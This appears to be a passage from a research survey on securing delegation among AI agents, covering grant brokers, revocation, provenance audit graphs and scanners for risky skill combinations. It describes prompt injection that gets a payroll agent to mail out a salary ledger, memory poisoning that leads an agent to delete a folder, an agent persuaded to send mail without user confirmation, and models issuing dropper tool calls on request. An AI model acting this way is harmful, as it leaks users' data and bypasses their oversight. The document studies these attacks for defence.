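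The table shows four of the nine. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity and renews its keys automatically. Biscuit is a token format that lets a token's holder add limits but never remove them. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect agents to tools, and its authorization rules are based on OAuth.

| Requirement | Token exchange | SPIFFE | Biscuit | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
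| Every grant traces back to a person | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Grants can only narrow | partly | no | yes | no |
| A stolen token is useless elsewhere | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Keys change automatically | no | yes | no | no |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | no | partly | partly | no |
| A tamper-evident record covers every action | partly | no | partly | partly |
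| The decision is made outside the model | no | no | yes | partly |

By these ratings, Biscuit and SPIFFE together would fully meet six requirements and partly meet the other two. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines such parts for agents that delegate to other agents. They based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and some are open to question. Another table in the paper lists partial key renewal and revocation for MCP, which this one marks as absent.

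The common agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. Developers can add their own controls, but many may not. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey in which Zhou and colleagues found that over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication.

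They then built a broker, a server that issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. It blocked four kinds of attack that all succeeded when agents shared one broad credential. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked only when the attacker could also present the victim's program identity.

One of the four attacks turned an agent into a confused deputy. A broker that checks grants can block such an attack only if the misuse falls outside the grant. If Ana has authorised mail to Northgate, the letter from Northgate can still trigger the attack.

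In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. That average is the size of the tasks the researchers chose to delegate, so the test confirms that the broker enforces narrow grants but doesn't show that real orchestrators would issue them. The simulations used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

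### When someone withdraws a grant

A signature can prove what a grant contained when an agent issued it, but not that the grant is still in force. Suppose Ana notices an error in the ledger at 14:05 and cancels the job. The mail worker may already have a message waiting in a queue and a signed grant that expires at 14:10. If the mail server checks only signatures and expiry times, it will still send the message.

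DelegateGuard keeps a table that records each grant, its holder and its parent. Revoking a grant marks it and every grant below it as revoked, and each action requires the whole chain to be active. Cancelling the orchestrator's grant therefore also stops the writer and the mail worker. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which a worker tried to finish its job after someone had cancelled it. DelegateGuard stopped all five, while a fixed list of allowed destinations let them through because the destinations were still on the list.

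The correct result of withdrawing a grant is less obvious when an agent has received the same right twice. Suppose Ana grants mail access to the orchestrator, which passes it to the worker. In a second case, Ana also grants it to the worker directly. If she then withdraws the orchestrator's grant, the worker loses access in the first case and keeps it in the second. Before the withdrawal, both agents can send mail in either case, so an auditor can't tell from a list of current permissions whether the worker should keep access.

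*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a system has to remember to get such cases right. It considers a line of N agents, each passing a right to the next, and extra grants that skip over one or more agents. None of the N(N−1)/2 possible extra grants changes who can currently obtain the right through whom, but any of them can matter after a revocation. With ten agents, there are 45 such grants and 2^45 possible combinations, about 35 trillion. A server can still easily record which grants exist, because it needs only one bit for each possible grant.

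Language models did much worse when they had to keep this record themselves. Choi and colleagues tested them on pairs of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation, and counted a pair as solved only if both answers were right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history. It solved none from a short summary, which was identical for both histories in each pair.

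In another test, two open models updated their own notes as grants and revocations arrived.

| Model | Pairs solved from its own notes | Pairs solved from an exact record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record fitted within the space allowed for the notes, so lack of room doesn't explain the difference. Choi and colleagues also ran Qwen with and without a gate that checked each proposed action against a trusted record. It proposed eight unauthorised actions in each set of 128 runs. All eight took effect without the gate, and none did with it.

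### Delegation as a contract

If a server has to look up the current state of every grant anyway, the limits could stay on the server too. Ibrahim and Li propose something close to this, borrowing the idea of delegation from contract law, where one party hands a duty to another on agreed terms. A grant in their system can include conditions, such as an expiry time or a restriction to the company network, which the server evaluates at each request. A token may still notify the server of a grant, but the server records the grant in a graph of people, agents, sessions and resources, and uses that graph to decide whether to allow a request.

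An agent may open a folder only if, when it asks, a chain of valid grants leads back to a person who may open the folder, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs. Ibrahim and Li prove that every access the server allows an agent meets both conditions if the graph follows their rules. If someone removes a link and no other valid chain exists, the agent's next request fails.

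However, the proof doesn't guarantee attenuation. It requires the agent to have a session with a suitable scope, but that session needn't fall within the scope of the agent above it, so an orchestrator confined to one project could have a sub-agent whose session covers the whole department. The proof also doesn't require each grant in the chain to mention the permission in question. If Ana can read and edit a folder, an agent she meant to give only read access could end up able to edit it too. Ibrahim and Li leave it to the policy designer to add conditions that prevent these outcomes.

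The tests used simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case. The average check in that case took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents, because a few requests were much slower.

Ibrahim and Li assume that the server is in a single trusted domain and that every agent can reach it, so their design would not help Ana's bank unless the bank trusted her firm's server. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker has a similar limit because checking its signatures requires a secret key that only the broker holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check AgentCap's signatures, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list delegation between separately run organisations as future work.

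## The view that authority should be reconstructed from records

Suppose Ana's firm has adopted precautions from all three earlier views. Its mail tool can write only to the eight department heads, its monitor stops outside influence from causing secrets to leave the firm, and each agent has narrower permissions than the agent above it. The orchestrator then opens a letter asking for the full ledger to be sent with each summary, and complies. The mail worker sends the ledger to the head of sales, whose account forwards all mail to a private address.

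This email takes the salaries out of the firm, and no check stops it, although each works as designed. The worst-case model has no rule about forwarding, and the monitor treats mail to a department head as internal. Every grant allows the head of sales as a recipient, and none limits what a message may contain.

Each of those checks needed someone to describe the danger beforehand, and nobody can describe every dangerous combination. Some researchers conclude that an auditor must be able to establish afterwards who authorised an action and what caused it. The firm needs those answers to decide which grants to withdraw, which stored data to delete and who is responsible. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action an agent takes on a person's behalf must stay within what that person delegated, and that the person should be able to trace and contest it. They found few documented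 deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

Records also let an auditor check the same actions more than once. A monitor has to evaluate an action before it takes effect, using the rules it has at that moment. An auditor who learns about the forwarding a month later can write a new rule and search last month's records with it.

### What a log can answer

An ordinary log of the incident might look like this:

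```
14:02  orchestrator  read_ledger
14:03  orchestrator  read_inbox
14:04  orchestrator  message to writer
14:05  writer        message to mail worker
14:06  mail worker   send_mail  to: head of sales  attached: full ledger
```

This is a flat log, a list of events in time order. An auditor can use it to see what happened, but not whether the letter influenced the email or whose grant allowed the worker to send it. Answering those questions takes two more fields. In the table below, L1 is Ana's grant to read the ledger, and M1, M2 and M3 are the three mail grants that run from Ana through the orchestrator and the writer to the mail worker.

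| Event | Inputs the component had | Grant used |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator reads the ledger | Ana's request | L1 |
| 2. Orchestrator reads the inbox | Ana's request, ledger | M1 |
| 3. Orchestrator instructs the writer | Ana's request, ledger, mail including the letter | none needed |
| 4. Writer passes on the message | the orchestrator's instructions and the ledger | none needed |
| 5. Mail worker sends the message | the writer's message and the ledger | M3 |

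The auditor can now follow the inputs back from event 5 to the letter, so the letter is a possible cause. The last column shows that the leak used two separate grants from Ana, one allowing the orchestrator to read the ledger and one allowing mail to the head of sales. Ana had asked for a summary, and no record shows her asking for the two grants to be used together. The forwarding took place in the mail system, so the auditor also needs that system's log.

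Like the arrows in the event graph that FORGE uses to block actions, the inputs column shows what each component received but not which inputs affected what it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, treats using an input and depending on it as separate relations. Software can log that a step used an input, but establishing that the step depended on it requires finding out what would have happened without it, for example by replaying the step with the input removed.

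In Ana's case, the auditor would rerun event 3 several times with the letter and several times without it, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If the orchestrator attached the full ledger in nine of ten runs with the letter and in none of ten without it, the auditor would have good evidence that the letter was the cause. This test is possible only if the firm kept the exact inputs and still has access to the same version of the model. Those inputs include the salaries, so the record needs as much protection as the ledger itself.

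Asking the model why it attached the ledger is a poor substitute for a replay. Wang and colleagues treat a model's stated reasons as its own declaration, because it may act on something it never mentions or cite a passage it did not use. They recommend that a developer with a limited budget log each step and spend the rest on replay and careful annotation. A more detailed log would still not show which inputs affected the model's action.

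They also distinguish influence from support. The letter may have caused the agent to attach the ledger, but it gave the agent no good reason to send it, because the letter's author had no right to decide who receives the ledger. An audit that looked only at causes would miss this difference, since Ana's own request also caused the email. Without her request, the agent would have sent nothing.

### Following "acted on behalf of"

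To answer the question about grants, the auditor needs a record of who was acting for whom. PROV, a vocabulary for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, has a relation for this called `actedOnBehalfOf`. It links a delegate to the party that remains responsible for the delegate's work, and it can also name the activity that the delegation covers. PROV uses the word "agent" for anything that bears responsibility, so Ana counts as one too. The records for her job would be:

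```
actedOnBehalfOf(mail-worker, writer, payroll-job)
actedOnBehalfOf(writer, orchestrator, payroll-job)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, ana, payroll-job)
```

The auditor starts with the component that sent the email and looks for a record with that component in first place. The mail worker leads to the writer, the writer to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator to Ana. No record has Ana in first place, so the search stops, and the auditor has recovered the whole delegation chain. In Datalog, the language FORGE uses for its policies, two rules perform the same search:

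```
ActsFor(x, y, job) :- actedOnBehalfOf(x, y, job).
ActsFor(x, z, job) :- actedOnBehalfOf(x, y, job), ActsFor(y, z, job).
```

This is another fixpoint calculation. The first rule produces the three direct links. The second rule adds that the mail worker acts for the orchestrator and that the writer acts for Ana. In the next round, it adds that the mail worker acts for Ana. A further round adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

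The job has to match at every step. Suppose the same writer also prepares holiday notices for Ben in human resources. Without the third field, the search would run from the mail worker to the writer and then to both Ana and Ben, and the auditor might blame Ben for an email he knew nothing about. PROV makes this field optional, so valid records can still be ambiguous.

Even with the job recorded, the delegations may not form a single chain. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among several agents can branch and merge. If Ana had also granted the worker mail access directly, two chains would lead back to her, and the auditor would need the identifier of the grant the worker actually used.

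A complete chain also doesn't prove that the action was allowed. The auditor has to compare the email with the terms of M1, M2 and M3 and check that all three were in force at 14:06. If Ana had cancelled the job at 14:05, the chain of names would look the same, but the worker would have had no authority to send anything. The records therefore have to include the limits of each grant and the time of any revocation.

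### Agent-BOM's two layers

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph for such investigations called Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product. Software companies already publish such lists so that customers can check whether a program contains a faulty component. A list of parts can't show what an agent did with them, so Agent-BOM adds a second layer that covers the agent's run.

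The first layer covers the agent and its code, model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory, all of which exist before or between runs. Li and colleagues collect these from code, configuration files and tool descriptions before or during the agent's startup. The second layer records the run itself. Its nodes stand for outside input and the agent's goal, current context, reasoning, decisions, actions and what it observed afterwards. Some of these come from ordinary logs. For the rest, the researchers add recording code where the agent assembles its context and prompt and where the model's output affects a later step.

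Four families of arrows join the nodes:

| Family | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | `loads_tool` | an agent has a certain tool |
| Course of the run | `influences` | one state affects a later one |
| Links between the layers | `invokes`, `reads_from`, `writes_to` | an action calls a tool, or a step reads or writes memory |
| Links between agents | `sends_to`, `delegates_to` | one agent passes a message or a task to another |

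Nodes and arrows also have attributes, such as the source of a piece of content, how much the firm trusts that source, and whether the user confirmed an action.

The `delegates_to` arrow points from the delegating agent to the agent that receives the task, the reverse of PROV's relation. An auditor can follow these arrows backwards to recover the names in a delegation chain. Li and colleagues list attributes for links between agents, including both agents' identities and whether the sender was authenticated, but not the terms of a grant, such as its allowed recipients or expiry time. Ana's auditor would have to add those terms before checking whether the email was within M3.

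An audit rule has four parts: a kind of node or arrow to start from, a backward search for the source, a forward search for the consequences, and the conditions that the whole path must meet. Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each entry in a list of major agent risks published by OWASP, a security organisation.

### A poisoned memory

This kind of search is much harder when an agent keeps memories between sessions, because the cause and the harm may be weeks apart. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents* that an attacker can plant a false memory in one ordinary conversation, and that it may take effect long after the conversation ends. Checking the current prompt doesn't help, since the harmful text is already in storage. They argue that every outside effect must stay traceable to the stored state that authorised it. They surveyed 435 works and found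 more research on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing or repairing it.

Li and colleagues staged an attack of this kind on OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, memory, email and other tools, with GPT-5 as its model. The attacker presents a command that deletes the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule, and the agent stores it as a user preference. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and runs it. In simplified form, the graph contains these two paths:

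```
Session 1: outside input -> context -> reasoning -> decision
           -> action -writes_to-> memory

Session 2: context -reads_from-> memory
           context -> reasoning -> decision -> action -invokes-> tool
           tool result: folder deleted
```

The memory node belongs to the first layer, so it outlasts both sessions and connects them. The audit's two rules overlap at that node.

| Part of the rule | Memory poisoning | Tool misuse |
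|---|---|---|
| Start | the step that stores the command | the tool call that contains the command |
| Search backwards | to the outside input | through the context to the stored memory |
| Search forwards | to later steps that use the memory | to the result, a deleted folder |
| Conditions | the source is untrusted, and the memory affects a later step | the command is dangerous, untrusted content led to it, and the damage exceeds the task |

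An auditor who begins with the missing folder can trace back from the tool call to the second session's context, then to the memory, and then to the first session's input. The search has to follow the `reads_from` arrow forwards and the others backwards, because `reads_from` points from the context to the memory.

The poisoning rule may detect an attack too late to prevent the deletion, because it requires that the stored text has already affected a later step. An audit between the two sessions would find a suspicious memory from an untrusted source, but the rule would not yet flag it as an attack. The firm could drop that requirement, but it would then have to investigate many entries that never do any harm.

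This case establishes a cause but involves only one agent and no delegation. Another of the four scenarios comes closer to a dispute over authority. A malicious agent tells a second agent that it may send email without the user's confirmation, and the second agent stores this as a trusted preference. When the user later asks for an email, the second agent sends it without confirmation. The graph shows that the user requested the email and that the permission to skip confirmation came from the malicious agent. A log of tool calls would show only an email that the user asked for.

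Li and colleagues report that Agent-BOM reconstructed the attacks in all four scenarios, which together cover the ten OWASP risks. They give no detection or false-alarm rates. They chose the attacks and wrote the rules for the same ten risks, so the test shows that the graph can represent these attacks but not how often an auditor would find an unfamiliar one. Some conditions also require a person or another model to judge whether a goal has strayed from the user's request or a command is dangerous.

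The method assumes that the recording code is correct and that nobody can alter what it collects. If a framework doesn't expose how it builds the context or reads memory, the graph will have gaps, and a path that runs through a gap will seem to end there. Unrecorded channels are a larger problem, and they also affect limits enforced during a run.

### Whether anyone can rely on the records

The assumption about tampering matters because the firm that runs an agent usually keeps the agent's log. If Northgate accused Ana's firm of leaking its data, the firm could delete the line about the letter before handing over the log. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signed, attested or tamper-evident traces in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed.

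A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it are detectable. A common method is to store in each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The firm could still recompute all the later hashes, so it also has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider from time to time. The method proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit, not that they were true when the software wrote them or that the software recorded every event.

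The survey also found few ways to measure how well a system reconstructs a run. None of the 25 benchmark entries in its catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, the outside effects and any repair. Existing benchmarks cover parts of the chain, such as whether a source supports a claim or which agent caused a failure. Even the share of events that a log captured is hard to measure, because nobody has a record of the missing ones. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test system that records everything and comparing the ordinary log with that full record.

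These findings cover only works that the researchers reached by following citations from 15 starting points, and there was no independent second coder. Other projects do propose signed or hash-linked records. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) draws on several of them to test the narrower question of whether a set of records is sufficient to explain one particular decision.

Solozobov's benchmark has 64 synthetic cases based on eight kinds of record, including reasoning traces, signed delegation chains and tool-firewall logs. It includes eight questions about each decision. One is about "principal authority", meaning on whose behalf the agent acted and which chain of delegation or approval authorised it. Others are about who acted, which policy applied and which version of the model was in use. Solozobov left the records complete in eight cases and damaged them in the other 56, for example by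 removing the delegation evidence or making two identities conflict.

He then applied simple checks that accept the records if they contain a certain kind of object.

| Check | Wrongly accepted, all 64 cases | Wrongly accepted, 8 cases without delegation evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trace is present | 48 | 8 |
| The records fit a valid schema | 48 | 8 |
| A ledger entry is present | 32 | 8 |
| The format's own validator passes | 0 | 0 |

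All three presence checks gave the wrong result whenever the delegation evidence was missing. Ana's firm could make the same mistake. If its log lost the column of grants, it would still contain the five events with their times and inputs, so a check that only looks for a trace would pass. But the auditor would not know on whose authority the mail worker had acted.

The 75% error rate for the first two checks is weak evidence of how they would perform on real systems. Solozobov built 56 of the 64 cases to be insufficient, so a check that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. He labeled the cases using his own rules, without human reviewers. He also tested a scorer that scores each of the eight properties separately. It never accepted an insufficient record, but it classified only 56.25% of the properties correctly, and for principal authority it was right in 32 of 64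 cases. It did no better than the validators at deciding whether to accept a whole record.

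## How many flagged combinations are real

A firm's records show which combinations of tools have already caused harm, but an audit before deployment has to predict which ones will, and it will flag some that never do. The firm should act on every flagged combination if most are real dangers, but if very few are, someone has to sort them from the false alarms, which makes the audit much less useful. Published figures for the share that are real differ widely, partly because researchers count different things.

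A scanner flags a combination when its parts together have a forbidden set of capabilities. A flagged combination is valid if those capabilities exist and the harm could plausibly follow. It is realized when a model issues the tool calls that the combination makes possible. Suppose Ana installs one skill that reads expense files and another that is described as posting to a chat service. A scanner flags the pair because together they appear able to read files and send data out. If the second skill only mentions the chat service in its instructions and can't connect to it, the flag is false. If both skills work as described, the pair may be valid, but it is realized only when a model reads a file with one and posts its contents with the other.

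### Flagged pairs on ClawHub

Spera's proof shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often this happens. Wang and colleagues built a system called SkillReact to measure the frequency in the ClawHub registry. They tried to download all 5,128 skills that their crawler found and obtained 1,520. When they rechecked 286 of the failed downloads, they could retrieve 269, so faults in the crawler probably caused many of the failures.

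SkillReact searches each skill's instructions and code for fixed text patterns and uses them to assign the skill up to eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, contacting outside servers, accepting network connections, reading environment variables (settings that often include keys), starting other programs, using credentials and collecting information about the system. It then looks for ten forbidden combinations. The last column of the table comes from an audit of 20 examples of each combination.

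| Forbidden combination | Capabilities required | Flagged pairs | Valid in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | read files, contact servers | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Environment exfiltration | read environment, contact servers | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Credential theft | use credentials, contact servers | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Lethal trifecta | use credentials, read files, contact servers | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
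| System reconnaissance | collect system information, contact servers | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
| Privilege escalation | read environment, start programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
| Persistent backdoor | write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 of 20 |
| Dropper | contact servers, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |
| Lateral movement | use credentials, contact servers, start programs | 779 | 2 of 20 |
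| Reverse shell | accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 of 20 |

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one of the ten forbidden combinations on their own. The other 651 matched none individually. They form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of them.

Most of these flags depend on one capability, contacting outside servers. When Wang and colleagues removed the text patterns for it, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%. The raw figure therefore mainly reflects how common it is for one skill to use the network and another to read something private.

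### The audit of 200 hits

One pair can match several combinations. For example, every pair that matches the lethal trifecta also matches data exfiltration and credential theft. The 47,075 flagged pairs therefore produced 78,878 hits, where a hit is one pair matching one combination. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 hits for each of the ten combinations. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, marked each hit separately after reading both skills' instructions and the scanner's evidence, and a person then gave the final verdict.

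The person rejected a hit if the scanner had inferred a capability from a passing mention in the documentation, or if the capabilities were real but no plausible use of the two skills would lead to the harm. Of the 200 hits, 39 were valid.

A plain average across combinations puts the share of valid hits at 19.5%, but it gives the 56 reverse-shell hits as much weight as the 33,708 data-exfiltration hits. The researchers therefore weighted each combination by its share of all hits and obtained 18.2%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. This estimate is sensitive to a few verdicts because data exfiltration accounts for 42.7% of the weight but was judged on just 20 hits, two of them valid. If five had been valid, the overall estimate would have been about 24.6%.

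The 18.2% is a rate per hit, and the rate per pair could be quite different. Suppose a scanner flags three pairs. Pair A matches three combinations, and pairs B and C match one each, for a total of five hits. If all of pair A's hits are valid and the others are not, 60% of hits are valid but only one pair in three is dangerous. If only the hits on B and C are valid, the rate per hit falls to 40%, but two pairs in three are dangerous.

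If the 18.2% rate holds for all 78,878 hits, about 14,356 of them are valid. Every dangerous pair has at least one valid hit, so at most 14,356 pairs are dangerous, or 6.78% of all 211,575. Wang and colleagues also give 4.05%, or about 8,567 pairs, assuming that all hits on the same pair are valid or invalid together. They would also need to assume that dangerous pairs have no more hits on average than harmless ones. In the example where only pair A is dangerous, the first assumption holds, but the two rates are still 60% and 33%. The researchers acknowledge that real risks may cluster in pairs with many hits.

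At these rates, the scanner seems better suited to giving a reviewer a list of pairs to read than to blocking installations automatically. Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs in less than a millisecond whenever a user installs a skill. It blocks the installation if it finds any of the five combinations they rate as critical, and only warns the user about the other five. But only 15 of the 100 sampled hits for the critical combinations were valid, so an automatic block would mostly stop harmless installations.

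### How reliable the labels and verdicts are

The capability labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 skills and measured its agreement with the scanner using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.169 over the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for contacting outside servers but only 0.03 for reading files, and data exfiltration depends on both. The scanner and the model often disagreed, but a low kappa doesn't show which was wrong. Some text patterns also matched phrases that meant the opposite, such as "no API keys needed".

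The human audit corrects for part of this by removing false hits, but it can't restore harmless skills that SkillReact excluded before forming pairs because a stray phrase made them look dangerous on their own. The audit also covered no unflagged pairs, so it can't show how many dangerous ones the scanner missed. If 5% of the 164,500 unflagged pairs were dangerous, that would be 8,225 pairs, nearly as many as the 8,567 that the researchers estimate among the flagged ones. The 22.25% is therefore a ceiling, as the researchers describe it, only if the text patterns miss very little.

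One researcher gave all the verdicts and could see both models' answers before deciding. The two models gave the same answer on 159 hits, and the researcher upheld that answer every time. The models may have been right each time, or the researcher may have tended to accept a shared answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a second reviewer and a blind review.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models treat a scanner's output by giving them C and C++ functions with notes from a code analyser, some of which were false. When a note wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, the models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than the false assurances.

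SkillReact's evidence that a skill has some capability resembles an alarm, so models may well check it. But the models also read the skills' documentation, which may contain assurances, such as a promise that the skill works offline. If the models gave these assurances too much weight, the 18.2% estimate would be too low. Liu and Gao tested only single functions, so nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for skills.

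The choice of model can also change the result. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models audit the same 20 popular ClawHub skills. The strictest model approved 55% of them and the most lenient approved 95%. In a larger run with one model, *SkillProbe* reported 75,373 risk links among 499 skills. But a link joins any two skills that share a type of risk, even if neither can pass anything to the other, so 100 skills that share one type create 4,950 links. *SkillProbe* reports no human check of these links, so its count can't confirm or contradict SkillReact's.

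### Whether models carry out the combinations

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would issue the tool calls. They focused on the dropper, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it, and chose 13 flagged pairs that all included the same popular notes skill. Each agent received the text of both skills and a direct request to carry out the dropper. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued calls for both steps in 36 of 39 trials and for the download alone in the other three. They then repeated the test on three of the pairs with fresh settings, so that earlier use couldn't affect the results.

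| Model | Download and run | Download only | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The table counts the calls that the models issued. The researchers did not check whether any program arrived or ran.

How often a model issues forbidden calls also depends on the test. In an earlier set of trials, the agents received only abstract descriptions of the two skills, and the requests covered three forbidden combinations. Sonnet 4.6 issued forbidden calls in 10 of those 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4, the reverse of their order in the table. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate in one study will apply to another task.

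These trials don't show that the pair of skills caused the behaviour, because the request alone might have been enough. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept the dropper request the same and changed only the installed skills. They used six models from other companies, with three runs each.

| Installed skills | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Notes skill only | 12 of 18 |
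| Partner skill only | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| Dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and the dropper pair had no visible effect compared with two unrelated skills. The researchers conclude that installed skills determine what an agent can reach, while whether the agent uses that access depends on the model. The control supports the claim about the model, at least for direct requests.

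The scanner assumes what the skills let an agent reach, and these tests didn't examine that assumption. The Claude agents always had a shell, which can download and run a program without any skills, so the dropper pair adds nothing to such an agent's authority. A pair matters when its skills supply tools that the agent would otherwise lack, as when Ana's agent can't reach the ledger or the mail server until she installs the skills.

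The six models in the control could only reply in text, which is a poor guide to what a model does with tools. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same attacks twice, once by judging their written answers and once by giving them working tools in an isolated environment. In 12,000 matched cases, the models caused harm with tools 347 times, and in 291 of those cases their written answers had passed. Each test used a separate call to the model, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even so, the control might have had different results if the models had been given tools.

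Ana's auditor worries that Ana will ask for an ordinary summary and the agent will do something harmful with the ledger while producing it. Directly asking an agent for a dropper also doesn't test for that danger.

### Data that agents send without being asked

Lin and colleagues tested that kind of task with AgentRaft. No attacker is involved. A user asks an agent to pass on part of a record, and AgentRaft checks whether the agent passes on more. The researchers define the over-exposed data as:

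over-exposed = (sent \ (requested ∪ necessary)) ∩ retrieved

Over-exposed data is everything the agent retrieved and sent that the user had not requested and the task did not need. Suppose Ana asks the agent to email Northgate the date and total of the June payroll. The agent opens a ledger entry that also lists employees' bank account numbers and attaches the whole entry, so the account numbers are over-exposed.

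AgentRaft begins with a graph of the agent's tools. It adds a link from one function to another if the output of the first has a type that the second can accept, such as text. A language model then removes links that make no sense, such as one from reading an email to reading an unrelated file. Lin and colleagues report that the resulting graph contained 301 correct links and 11 false ones, and missed 20. They call it an over-approximation of all meaningful tool combinations, but a sound audit requires a graph that misses none.

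The program then searches for every loop-free path from a function that retrieves a user's data to one that sends or stores it. It turns each path into about five requests that lead the agent through the steps and specify which fields to pass on. For Ana's agent, one request might ask it to read the June entry and email its date and total to Northgate. While the agent works, AgentRaft labels every retrieved field that the user did not ask for and checks whether it reaches the last function. Three language models vote on whether the task needed that field.

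The researchers collected 6,675 tools from a public directory to learn which kinds were common, but ran their tests on four agents they had built themselves, with 121 functions in total. The agents used GPT-5.1 and followed the intended path in 93.74% of the requests.

| Level | Total | With over-exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through the tools | 608 | 347 | 57.07% |
| Requests | 3,035 | 1,158 | 38.15% |
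| Fields sent in those 1,158 requests | 2,756 | 1,803 | 65.42% |

The share is higher for paths than for requests because each path had about five chances to fail. An affected path led to over-exposure in 3.3 of its five requests on average. If over-exposure had been equally likely on every path, about 91% of paths would have shown it at least once. Some paths are therefore much more prone to it than others, which helps an auditor decide what to fix first.

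Over-exposed data did not always leave the user's systems. The data-management agent, which accounts for 52 of the 347 paths, could write only to files, folders, spreadsheets, charts, dashboards and a database. An unneeded field in a local file may still be a problem, but a smaller one than a bank account number emailed to another firm.

The panel of models was accurate when people checked it on a sample of 400 requests. Of the fields it called over-exposed, 97.48% really were, and it found 98.25% of all the over-exposed fields in the sample. But the sample came from requests already known to have over-exposure, so it gives little idea of how many cases the panel missed among the other 1,877 requests.

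### Guided and random requests

Lin and colleagues also compared AgentRaft's requests with random ones that a language model wrote without the graph. They tested both on one of the four agents, which had 94 paths known to over-expose data. AgentRaft's first 50 requests revealed 69.15% of these paths, and its first 150 revealed nearly 99%. The first 300 random requests revealed only 18% to 20%.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. AgentRaft had already found 94 such paths in that agent, so the comparison seems to measure how quickly each method rediscovers AgentRaft's results. 69.15% of 94 is 65 paths, which is more than the number of requests, so some requests must have counted for several paths. The paper doesn't explain how.

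Guidance also helped in *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20 open-source agent programs and found 2,388 sequences of tools that might be dangerous. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. Revising requests in response to what the agent did raised the share of sequences that agents carried out from 27.05% to 95.45%. Auditors who try a few random requests and see nothing happen have therefore learned little about whether a combination is safe.

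### Why 18.2% and 57.07% are not rival estimates

The two main figures differ in almost every respect, so they can't be read as low and high estimates of the same quantity.

| | SkillReact | AgentRaft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | ten combinations that could serve an attack | sending or storing more data than the user asked for |
| Denominator | 78,878 hits that a scanner had already flagged | 608 possible paths through four agents |
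| Trigger | none, because the figure comes from reading the skills | about five guided requests for each path |
| Counted when | a reviewer finds the harm plausible | an agent passes on unneeded data |
| Result | 18.2% | 57.07% |

The studies also start from different knowledge of the tools. SkillReact infers capabilities from text, and some of its hits fail because an inferred capability doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues knew what their functions did and marked by hand which ones retrieved data and which passed it on. The same pair of tools could also count in one study but not in the other. A reviewer might judge an expense reader and a mail tool harmless together because there is no plausible attack, yet an agent that uses both might still attach the whole expense file when the user wanted one figure.

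Ana's auditor can't tell from either figure what share of her agent's flagged combinations will cause harm. SkillReact suggests that a careful reading will rule out most of a crude scanner's hits. AgentRaft suggests that when an agent combines tools that read and pass on private data, it often passes on too much.

### A study that could settle the question

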